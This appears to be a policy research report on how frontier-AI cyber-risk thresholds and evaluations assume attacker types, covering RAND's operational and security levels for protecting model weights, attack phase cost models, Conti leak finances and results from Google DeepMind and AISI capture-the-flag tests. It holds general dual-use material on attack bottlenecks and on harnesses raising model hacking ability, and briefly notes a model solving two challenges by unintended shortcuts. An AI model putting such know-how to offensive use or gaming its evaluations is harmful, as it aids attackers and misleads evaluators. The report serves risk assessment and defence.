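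Like other single scales, RAND's fits poorly when an attacker is strong in one respect and weak in another, and users then have to choose the closest level. Zhang would instead describe attackers by six separate attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. But six attributes don't give a single ranking, so two people who agree on the profiles of two groups could still disagree about which group is more dangerous.

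Insiders are the hardest attackers to place on a single scale. A disgruntled researcher might have no hacking skills and no budget, which would suggest OC1, but may already have permission to open files that a syndicate spends months trying to reach. RAND puts both the insider and the syndicate at OC3 because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. OC3 therefore partly reflects the defender's costs, although the levels are supposed to rank attacks.

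RAND scored each vector for whichever attacker in the category could perform it best. The OC3 column can therefore combine the strengths of an insider with those of a criminal syndicate, and may overstate what any single OC3 attacker can do. For example, the score for direct physical access to sensitive systems rises from 1 at OC2 to 3 at OC3, and employees who already work in the building may account for much of that increase.

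The monotonic rule also fits poorly just above OC3. An OC3 insider may have the access of a senior researcher at the target company, so the rule, taken literally, implies that every OC4 operation has that access too. But RAND gives OC4 operations only a 60–80% chance of success with bribery and 40–60% with getting an agent hired. A foreign intelligence service has many more ways to get in than an employee does, but it may still lack that employee's access.

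A test of uplift "at OC3" would therefore have to specify the kind of attacker. A syndicate might gain a lot from a model that finds flaws in the company's remote-access software. An employee with a valid login doesn't need those flaws and would gain more from advice on copying a very large file without setting off an alarm.

### From operations to security levels

RAND started from the feasibility scores to decide which measures to include in each of its security levels, SL1 to SL5. Protection against a vector starts at the lowest security level whose matching operational capacity (OC) level scores above 1 for that vector. Finding a single zero-day scores 1 at OC1 and 2 at OC2, so protection against it starts at SL2. Getting an agent hired does not score above 1 until OC4, so protection starts at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists of measures with its experts, for example to add backup defences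 in case one fails.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Most of OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | OC3 | A programme to detect insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most of OC4 | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
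| SL5 | Most of OC5 | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" operations at the matching OC level, but for SL5 it requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

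*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises RAND for never giving a probability for "likely", even though RAND describes the attacker in numbers, such as $10,000 and several weeks. Two companies could both claim SL2 while one expects to stop 60% of OC2 operations and the other 95%.

The feasibility scores can't fill this gap because they all assume a victim at about SL1, so they don't estimate how an OC3 operation would fare against a system at SL3. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights. This is why amateurs (OC1) can have a 40–60% chance of success with social engineering against a company at SL1, even though such a company is supposed to be able to stop them. An amateur who gets one employee's password may get no further.

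Testers can use the security levels to describe uplift in practical terms. If a model enabled OC2 attackers to achieve what previously took an OC3 operation, a system built to SL2 would no longer be safe from the attackers it was designed to stop. Its owner would have to add SL3 protection, even though the attackers had no more money or staff than before.

### The 2026 scores for algorithmic insights

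In July 2026 RAND applied its operational levels, with their definitions unchanged, to the theft of algorithmic insights. These are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better, such as a more efficient way of training them. A company can lock away model weights, which are a huge file, on a few servers, but an insight may be in a researcher's head, and a thief might learn it from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

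Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, half of them in person, around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They listed 44 attack vectors, 38 from the earlier framework and six new ones. The new vectors include former employees, shoulder surfing (reading a screen over someone's shoulder) and drawing out information in casual conversation.

The experts judged several vectors feasible at every level, even OC1, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, social engineering, former employees and tampering with software from outside suppliers. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender's people and procedures fail, so the attacker needs little skill. Tampering with hardware suppliers was much harder for OC1 and OC2 operations because it takes physical access, contacts in manufacturing or a long-term presence.

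An attack at a low operational level can therefore still cause a large loss. An amateur who finds a password a researcher accidentally published might steal an idea that a company spent years and a fortune developing. Extra skill from an AI model would add little to that theft, but a model that searched the internet for exposed passwords could make such thefts more common.

Attacks through outside code scored only 1 at OC1 in 2024 and higher in the later study, but the difference isn't reliable evidence that amateurs have improved. The later study concerned a different target, and its experts rated each attack as either feasible or not. RAND then combined those ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score on that scale seems to show that many experts thought an attack feasible, while a 5 in the 2024 table means a chance of success above 80%.

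RAND matched the operational levels with five new insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, so a company's security level can now differ between its weights and its insights. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example, a company could protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights. The experts again agreed about the lower levels. At the higher levels, some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most experts with an intelligence background considered them essential.

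### Matching the Defense Science Board's tiers to RAND's levels

The Defense Science Board ranks groups by technique, while RAND ranks operations by resources, so one scale can't be converted directly into the other, even though both run from amateurs to the most powerful states. The dollar figures at the top aren't comparable either, because the Board's billions for Tier VI are the cost of entering the tier, while RAND's $1 billion for OC5 is the ceiling for one operation by a state that has already spent decades building its infrastructure.

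The scales also require different evidence. An investigator who finds a modified chip inside a computer can see the technique and make a reasonable guess at the tier, but can rarely tell how many people worked on it or what they spent. A test designer has the opposite problem, because it is easy to give a volunteer $10,000 and several weeks but much harder to find one who can plant a flaw in a commercial product.

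RAND and the Defense Science Board conflict most clearly on attacks through suppliers. The Defense Science Board reserves Tier V for states that can tamper with products before they reach the customer. RAND gives OC3 operations a 60–80% chance of success through a target's outside services, equipment or code. They differ partly because RAND's category includes tampering with freely available software, which is far easier than altering a chip in a factory.

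| DSB tier | Nearest OC level | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| I: uses other people's tools | OC1 | A group that buys all its tools can have far more money and staff than OC1 allows. |
| II: writes tools for known flaws | OC2 | RAND requires broad security skills at OC2 but does not require the attacker to write tools. |
| III: discovers new flaws | OC2 or OC3 | A gifted researcher working alone for a few weeks has the technique of Tier III and the resources of OC2. |
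| IV: organised teams that discover new flaws | OC3 for criminals, OC4 for states | The Board puts criminal and state teams in one tier, while RAND separates them by size and state support. |
| V: plants flaws in products | OC4 | RAND considers many attacks through suppliers feasible at OC3. |
| VI: combines hacking with spies and physical access, in many operations at once | OC4 or OC5 | RAND includes spies and physical operations from OC4 upwards, and its levels do not measure how many operations a state can run at once. |
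| No tier | OC3 (insiders) | The Board has no tier for an employee who acts alone. |

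## Where does each tier spend its effort across an attack?

Neither of the two main scales breaks down its dollar figures by attack phase, so a phase cost profile (how an attacker's money and labour divide among the phases) has to come from other evidence. The main sources are experts' estimates of what past attacks would cost to repeat, leaked files from criminals and contractors, and the prices of tools.

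### Fixed and marginal costs

A profile depends partly on how often attackers reuse what they have built. RAND's example is an exploit for the Chrome browser that lets an attacker run code on a victim's computer from a distance, and that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. An attacker can use it many times, so each operation bears only a share of this fixed cost:

cost per operation = fixed cost ÷ number of operations + marginal cost

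The exploit costs an attacker $500,000 per operation if it is used once, but only $10,000 per operation if it is used in 50. Suppose each operation also costs $20,000 (an invented figure) in staff time and rented servers, and a model halves either the exploit cost or the operating cost.

| | Cost of a single operation | Cost of each of 50 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | $520,000 | $30,000 |
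| Model halves the cost of the exploit | $270,000 | $25,000 |
| Model halves the marginal cost | $510,000 | $20,000 |

For the same attack, the exploit makes up 96% of the cost when the attacker has one target and a third of the cost per target when the attacker has 50. Halving the cost of the exploit would save the attacker with one target 48%, while halving the cost of everything else would save only 2%. For the attacker with 50 targets, the savings would be 17% and 33%.

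An exploit probably won't last fifty uses if the vendor notices the attacks and patches the flaw. A $500,000 exploit that stops working after five operations costs $100,000 per operation. Two states with equal budgets can therefore have different profiles just because one uses its exploits more freely.

### What a saving in one phase is worth

If a model makes some phases cheaper, the new total is the sum of each phase's cost divided by its speed-up:

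total cost after AI = C₁/s₁ + C₂/s₂ + … + Cₙ/sₙ

C is the cost of a phase without the model, and s is the factor by which the model reduces it. If the model doesn't help with a phase, s is 1. In the two invented profiles below, the small criminal crew spends half its money on gaining access, while the state team spends a fifth. Both then get a model that cuts the cost of access by a factor of ten.

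| Phase | Crew before | Crew after | State team before | State team after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 10 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Gaining access | 50 | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| Moving inside the network | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Theft or extortion | 25 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 100 | 82 |

The crew saves 45% of its total effort and the state team 18%. Even a model that eliminated the work of gaining access would save them only 50% and 20%, because the other phases would take as much effort as before. Cutting the effort of moving inside the network to a third would help the state team more, reducing its total by about 23% and the crew's by 10%.

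Percentages can mislead when budgets differ so much. At RAND's budget ceilings, 45% of an OC2 operation's $10,000 is $4,500, while 18% of an OC4 operation's $10 million is $1.8 million. The smaller sum could still matter more, depending on what it allows the attacker to do.

The formula also assumes that speeding up a phase reduces its whole cost. That is reasonable for programming but not for payments such as bribes. If half of the crew's access budget goes to a broker who sells stolen logins at a fixed price, the tenfold speed-up applies only to the other half, and the total saving drops from 45% to 22.5%.

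### The cost of an attack that succeeds

Most attackers fail some of the time, and they pay for the failures as well. The cost of one success is therefore higher than the cost of one attempt:

expected cost per success = expected cost of an attempt ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

Each p is the chance that an attacker who reaches a phase gets through it. The expected cost of an attempt is less than the cost of a complete attack, because an attacker who never gets in doesn't spend anything on the later phases.

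Suppose a complete attack costs the crew $10,000 and the state team $1 million, divided as in the profiles above. The chances of success are also invented.

| Phase | Crew's cost | Crew's chance | State team's cost | State team's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $1,000 | 100% | $250,000 | 100% |
| Gaining access | $5,000 | 20% | $200,000 | 80% |
| Moving inside the network | $1,500 | 50% | $350,000 | 50% |
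| Theft or extortion | $2,500 | 50% | $200,000 | 90% |

The crew pays $6,000 for the first two phases in every attempt. It reaches the third phase in 20% of attempts and the fourth in 10%, which adds averages of $300 and $250, so the average attempt costs $6,550. Only 5% of attempts succeed (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), so each success costs $131,000. The same calculation for the state team gives an average cost of $810,000 per attempt, a 36% success rate and a cost of $2.25 million per success.

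Making access ten times cheaper now cuts the crew's cost per success by 69%, to $41,000, and the state team's by 22%, to $1.75 million. Both savings are larger than under the first formula because attackers pay for access in every attempt but for the later phases only in some.

A model might instead raise an attacker's chance of success. If it doubled the crew's chance of getting in, from 20% to 40%, the effort per successful attack would fall by 46%. The state team already gets in 80% of the time, so even guaranteed entry would save it only 11%. It would gain more from help inside the network, where raising its chance of success from 50% to 75% would save 30%.

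Risk modellers use similar quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of succeeding at each tactic an attack requires, and the damage from a successful attack. If each attempt took less effort, such a model would show more attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls this "volume uplift" and calls a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift".

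### How Google DeepMind priced the phases of past attacks

Replacing the invented percentages with real ones is much harder. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* (Meland, Sindre and Haga, 2020) proposes that an analyst list the resources an attacker needs in each of the seven phases of the kill chain, along with the alternative ways of getting each one. Each alternative has a price range and a rating for how well evidence supports it. Adding up the cheapest alternative for each resource gives the minimum cost of the attack.

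Google DeepMind used a similar breakdown in its work on testing AI models. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a sudden fall in the cost of phases that used to keep less capable attackers out. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

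To choose which types of attack to study, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had recorded in over 20 countries. They chose seven, which they call archetypes, and looked for the points at which each usually becomes difficult.

| Archetype | Example | Some of the difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Democratic National Committee email leak, 2016 | Researching the target, creating a malicious attachment |
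| Malware | WannaCry, 2017 | Writing the program, evading detection, spreading it |
| Denial of service (flooding a system with traffic) | Attack on Dyn, 2016 | Generating enough traffic, getting past filters |
| Man-in-the-middle (intercepting communications) | Superfish adware, 2015 | Getting between the two parties, reading encrypted traffic |
| SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's forms) | TalkTalk data breach, 2015 | Finding a vulnerable form, getting past the site's firewall |
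| Zero-day attack | Stuxnet, 2010 | Discovering the flaw, writing a reliable exploit, keeping it secret |
| Cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page) | Attacks on Roundcube webmail, 2024 | Not given |

The 12,000 attempts show what attackers asked AI to do, which may differ from what they spend money on. The researchers also used the activity of known "advanced persistent threat" groups, many of which work for states, to judge how likely each archetype was. The basket may therefore represent beginners poorly.

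To estimate costs, Rodriguez and colleagues used 13 damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, the 2017 Equifax breach and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Ten offensive security experts at Google each took two of the attacks and estimated the working days and direct expenses for each phase. Seven attacks had two reviewers. The other six had one, and a second expert then commented on that reviewer's estimates. The researchers converted working days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

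| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

Weaponization, which includes writing the exploit and the malware, took the largest share of the cost. The last phase cost the most in dollars, but only because of the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without SolarWinds, the last phase's average falls to 11% and $16,500. The shares in the table add up to about 100%, so they are probably averages over all 13 attacks. If so, the last phase of SolarWinds cost some $6.6 million, about 97% of the campaign's total. That would make sense for spies who had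 to work through many victims' networks after getting in, but it is very different from the average attack.

For these estimates, the experts had to assume that a median Google security specialist would carry out every attack without AI, whoever had really done it. This makes the attacks comparable, but the estimates don't describe any tier because they leave out the differences between attackers that a tester would want to see.

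The 10% rule is also based only on expense. If a phase takes 5% of the budget but nine out of ten attempts fail there, it is the attacker's main problem, and the rule would not identify it. Finding such a phase requires success rates, which the experts did not estimate.

### The fifty challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from the security firm Pattern Labs. Each challenge covered at least one skill the researchers had identified as a bottleneck. The model had up to 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn.

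The paper gives two slightly different sets of results. Its introduction reports 12 challenges solved, and its results section reports 11:

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved, according to the introduction | Solved, according to the results section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman (checks that the model can follow instructions) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 0 | 1 |

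The model succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. It often failed because it got the syntax of a command wrong or kept trying small variations of the same idea. The researchers concluded that it could not carry out a complete attack or give much help with a damaging one.

The success rates for separate skills are more useful for showing where effort goes in an attack. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security (staying hidden and hard to trace), 30% at malware development, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues say that other tests give too little attention to evasion, and that the model's skill at it applies mainly in the installation and command-and-control phases.

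The Google experts estimate that those two phases together make up less than 10% of an average attack's cost. Making both ten times cheaper would save about 9% of the total, while the same improvement in weaponization would save 32%. Better evasion may still matter a great deal to an attacker whose operations are usually discovered, because it raises the chance of success. A tester therefore needs both formulas to judge how much a score in one phase matters.

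Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The model found an unintended shortcut in two of them, though the company's experts thought it could probably have solved both properly. Google DeepMind had also commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate a whole attack from reconnaissance onwards, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them.

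Completing a chain of stages is harder than completing any single stage, but this alone can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 challenges. A model with a 50% chance of passing each of four stages would succeed in about 6% of its attempts. Google DeepMind runs at least ten attempts at each challenge, so such a model would almost certainly have completed at least one. Most of the challenges probably contained at least one stage that Gemini 3 Pro could hardly ever pass. That stage would be the bottleneck for an attacker, however easy the model made the others.

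The 11 successes have the opposite problem, because Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if any one of up to 200 attempts works. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time, although an attacker would have to pay for all 200 attempts and risk discovery in each. These scores are also a year old. Google has since released Gemini 4, and Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October, so the zero does not establish a limit on current models.

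### Real records of what attackers spend

Records of what attackers actually spent are less complete than expert estimates of what an attack should cost, and few break the spending down by phase.

| Attackers | Type of record | Firmness on amounts | Firmness on phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low tier | Advertised prices of tools | Fair | Weak, because they leave out the buyer's time |
| Middle tier | Leaked chats and payments of the Conti ransomware group | Strong on wages, incomplete on the rest | Weak to fair |
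| State contractors | Leaked files of i-Soon and Knownsec | Weak | Weak |
| States | Total cyber budgets | Rough | None |
| Anyone who buys exploits | Exploit prices | Fair for buyers, weak for states that develop their own | Cover one part of one phase |

The evidence for beginners consists of prices. The Defense Science Board found in 2013 that attack toolkits cost $40 to $4,000, and RAND cites a USB cable, on sale for $180, that gives its owner full remote control of a device. These prices don't measure the time a low-tier attacker spends, which may be considerable even when the attacker spends very little money.

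The best records come from Conti, a criminal group that encrypted victims' files for ransom. In February 2022 a Ukrainian researcher leaked its internal chats in response to Russia's invasion. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) went through more than 168,000 messages, labelled 666 Bitcoin addresses by purpose and followed the payments. They traced $31.2 million in expenses: $21.9 million in salaries, $3.8 million in reimbursements for tools and services, and $5.4 million to addresses used for both.

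One manager's message to Conti's leader sets out a monthly payroll.

| Team | People | Monthly pay | Share of payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | 67% |
| Reverse engineering (working out how software functions) | 16 | $23,347 | 16% |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | 9% |
| Open-source intelligence | 4 | $9,000 | 6% |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | 3% |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | 100% |

The intelligence team's work presumably belongs to reconnaissance, which would put that phase at about 6% of the payroll. The table can't show much more, because two-thirds of the money went to a "main team" whose work it doesn't divide by phase. The payroll also covers only one manager's part of the organisation.

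More importantly, it leaves out most of the people who broke into networks. Ransomware groups usually leave break-ins to affiliates, who use the group's malware and split the ransom with the group. Gray and colleagues found 17 confirmed payments to Conti that the recipients immediately divided between two wallets. The group's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%, so the affiliate typically kept 80%.

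They used this pattern to identify another $57.4 million in likely ransom payments. If affiliates received 80% of that sum, they earned about $46 million, more than all the expenses in the leaked records. Counting the affiliates' share as a cost makes access and the work inside victims' networks Conti's largest expense, though salaries alone would suggest it was software and administration. Conti paid this share only when a victim paid, so the affiliates bore much of the cost of failed attempts.

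Conti's wages are another problem for Google DeepMind's estimates. The 81 people on the payroll earned an average of about $1,800 a month, or roughly $22,000 a year. The Google experts' time was valued at 23 times as much. Suppose one phase of an attack needs 50 days of programming and another needs $10,000 worth of stolen logins. At Google's rate, assuming 250 working days a year, the programming costs $100,000 and the logins are 9% of the total, just too little to count as a bottleneck. At Conti's rate, the programming costs about $4,300 and the logins are 70% of the total.

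The Conti figures are reliable but incomplete. Anyone can check the payments on the public Bitcoin ledger, and the gaps in the chats match known police disruptions. However, Gray and colleagues traced only $77.9 million of Conti's income over the whole period, while the analysis firm Chainalysis found $180 million for 2021 alone.

The evidence on state contractors is much weaker. In February 2024 somebody leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that works for the police, intelligence service and military. SentinelLabs' *Unmasking I-Soon* (2024) said the files fitted what researchers already knew, but their authenticity was then still undecided. In a Dark Reading article, the analyst Dakota Cary pointed to a price of $55,000 for targeting a government ministry.

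That is what the client paid, which may be more or less than the attack cost. It may also leave out the most expensive component. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the chats show China's Ministry of Public Security gave hacking companies access to working demonstrations of zero-days. A contractor that gets its exploits from the state, like the proxies the Defense Science Board warned about, can charge little, and its accounts would show almost no spending on weaponization.

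Documents from a second Chinese contractor, Knownsec, leaked in November 2025. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026) analysed images of 65 documents from a much larger collection, which is too small a sample to establish how the company divided its budget.

RAND collected some totals for states' own spending. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion to training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. These sums show the scale of the fixed costs but can't be divided among the phases of an attack, and training in particular benefits every phase.

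Exploit prices come closest to measuring the cost of a single attack step. RAND reported in 2026 that a zero-day costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million, but that range is too wide to use in a profile without knowing the target software. RAND's $500,000 figure for Chrome is an illustration, so it is weaker evidence than a recorded sale.

### How far a tier predicts the profile

A tier rules out some cost profiles. An OC2 operation with a $10,000 budget can't include a $500,000 exploit, so its costs must lie elsewhere. A tier also gives some indication of wages and of whether an attacker can spread fixed costs over many operations, but it is a much weaker guide to how attackers divide their money.

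Meland and colleagues tried to identify likely attackers by comparing the total cost of an attack with attackers' wealth. They found this was "not a very useful way" to do it, since the wealthiest attacker is often not the most likely. They also considered time, technical skill, access and willingness to break the law. All of these help to show who could carry out an attack, but a profile also depends on what the attacker wants.

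Consider three middle-tier groups with the same staff and budget:

- A group that spies for a client has to stay in the network unnoticed, perhaps for months, so much of its money goes on the work after it gets in. SolarWinds, a far larger operation, is an extreme example.
- A group that extorts money can be discovered as soon as it has encrypted the files. It needs negotiators and people to launder the ransom, whose work falls largely outside the kill chain.
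- A group that wants publicity may only need to take a website offline for a day. If it floods the site with traffic, it needs no way into the network and has nothing to steal, so nearly all its effort goes into generating traffic and getting past filters.

A model that made break-ins ten times cheaper would help the first two groups by different amounts and the third hardly at all. The Google experts also estimated that costs were spread more evenly across the phases in large data breaches than in the other attacks they examined.

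Where an attacker spends the most effort can depend as much on the target as on the attacker's aim. Meland and colleagues modelled an attack on a ship's electronic chart system that had no connection to the internet. Delivery was expensive because the attacker had to board the ship or bribe someone who worked there. If the owner connected the system to the internet to download new charts, that cost could largely disappear, and a different stage of the attack would become the bottleneck for the same attacker.

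## Which attackers do current AI thresholds and tests assume?

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum compared the thresholds six member companies use to decide when a model's cyber capabilities are dangerous, using the wording in force that January. Only Amazon and Microsoft described the attacker's skill. The other four described an attack, a target or an amount of harm.

### Who appears in the thresholds

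Amazon has the simplest threshold, which assumes a "moderately skilled actor". Microsoft has several levels. At Medium, a model helps a low-skilled attacker with phishing and similar tricks. At High, it helps a "low-to-medium skilled actor" carry out highly disruptive attacks, and at Critical it helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities. The attacks become much more serious across these levels, with little change in the attacker's skill. A model also reaches Critical if it enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to use new strategies against hardened (strongly defended) targets.

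Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes. The first is an automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best practices, such as installing every patch and requiring multifactor authentication. The second is finding and exploiting critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them. The third is widespread economic damage from scams.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published other wording that the comparison doesn't include. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still has one cyber level, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, has three tiers. Tier 2 repeats most of the High threshold from OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework but specifies uplift to "small organizations",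 without stating their size or skill.

Anthropic has changed the most. In January its entry in the comparison covered models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which has its own tiers.

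| Threshold | Date of wording | Attacker | Attack or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2026 | Moderately skilled | Finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their use |
| Microsoft, High | January 2026 | Low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | January 2026 | Low skill, or expert and well-resourced | Exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new strategies against hardened targets |
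| Meta | January 2026 | None | Automated break-ins, automated zero-day attacks or mass fraud |
| Google | April 2026 | None | Additional harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Undated | Small organisations | Automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Undated | None | Zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help |

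The Frontier Model Forum concludes that most frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally set no threshold for the most skilled. The second condition of Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. The Forum suggests that skilled, well-resourced groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms, but it adds that they could do great harm. The table only partly supports the claim about low-skilled attackers, because most of the thresholds don't mention skill and the attacker Amazon describes is not a beginner.

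A threshold that doesn't specify an attacker can still fit some attackers better than others. OpenAI's Tier 3 covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when the user supplies only a goal. The user's skill hardly matters in that case, so the threshold in effect includes beginners. The Tier 2 wording about removing "bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" fits a group that already runs attacks and wants to run more. Tier 2 is mainly about reducing the resources needed for each additional attack, while Tier 3 would also remove the need to acquire skill first.

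All three companies describe the attacker more precisely for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Google refers to "low to medium resourced actors", Anthropic to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI to novices with "a basic relevant technical background". One likely reason is that a person still has to do the laboratory work, so their abilities limit what the model can achieve, whereas a model used for hacking can do much of the work itself.

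Thresholds also use different baselines. Amazon counts only uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", while Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. If a new model helps an attacker exactly as much as a free model already on the internet, it arguably adds nothing by Amazon's definition, but by Google's it adds as much as the free model did. Google takes rival models into account later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

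A developer must also consider who might steal the model, and that attacker may not be the one who would gain most from using it. In its section on chemical and biological weapons, Google argues that the people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the model with an OC3-level operation. This argument doesn't extend to cyberattacks, because Google expects that well-resourced states might want such a model. It still recommends the same protection for both, slightly above RAND's SL2, arguing that automated defences could limit the damage and that stronger security would slow innovation.

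### Turning a tier into a test

These thresholds are not tests. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to start from a severe outcome, write down the attacker's skills, tools and resources, and trace the steps of the attack to find where AI help would matter most. A tester then has to make four choices to turn the result into a test. An OC2 operation, in which one person with broad security skills has several weeks and up to $10,000, can illustrate these choices.

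The tester defines the attacker by setting the people, time, budget and tools. When a model does the hacking, much of the budget goes on tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. This takes more money but no extra skill from the operator. A test with a low token limit therefore assumes a poor or impatient attacker, whatever tier the tester had in mind.

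Tools can matter even more. The consultancy Booz Allen gave Claude Sonnet 5 a threat score of 13, which ranked it 15th of 18. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the model rivalled the far higher-scoring Mythos once the firm added an attack harness, software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. An OC2 attacker could probably write a harness, and a beginner could use one that somebody else had published. A tester who gives the model only basic tools would underestimate what either attacker could do with it.

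The tester must also decide whether to assume the attacker can get past the model's safeguards. Testers often switch these off to measure the model's full ability, so the score applies to an attacker who has defeated them or who uses a model without any. This assumption is realistic for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

Thresholds differ in how precisely they describe the target. This matters because an OC2 attacker might easily break into a neglected server but fail against a bank. Meta's threshold specifies a fully patched network with multifactor authentication, which testers can build, while OpenAI's "reasonably hardened" could describe many different networks. The Frontier Model Forum found little agreement on what counts as best practice in security. RAND's security levels could serve as a common description of targets, although RAND wrote them for companies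 protecting AI models.

The test tasks should cover the attack phases that stop the chosen attacker or use the most of their resources. The Frontier Model Forum suggests checking five abilities: planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a network, and attacking a hardened target without human help. A lone professional may already be good at planning, so a test for OC2 should give more weight to the abilities one person is least likely to have.

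Comparing the model with an expert shows whether it could replace one. Measuring uplift means comparing OC2 attackers who have the model with similar people who don't, which usually requires a trial with human participants. A model that can't replace an expert could still provide substantial uplift, for instance by helping with the step that an attacker finds hardest.

The tester should also decide in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold. OpenAI sets performance levels for its automated tests beforehand but bases its final decision on all the evidence, including the judgement of outside experts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence but says it is still unclear which combination would be enough.

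Testers rarely have time to do all this for each tier. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute said that AISI chose automated tests partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release. These tests involve no human attacker, so testers assume one afterwards, when they interpret the score.

### AISI's skill ladder

AISI sorts its short hacking tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. Its July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 tasks from a set of 96.

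| Level | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Has a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The tasks include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, figuring out how compiled software works, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Each model gets five attempts at each task. Solving one more expert task in all five attempts would raise a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points, because there are so few expert tasks.

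No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such tasks. Open-weight models were a few months behind. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February at all four task levels.

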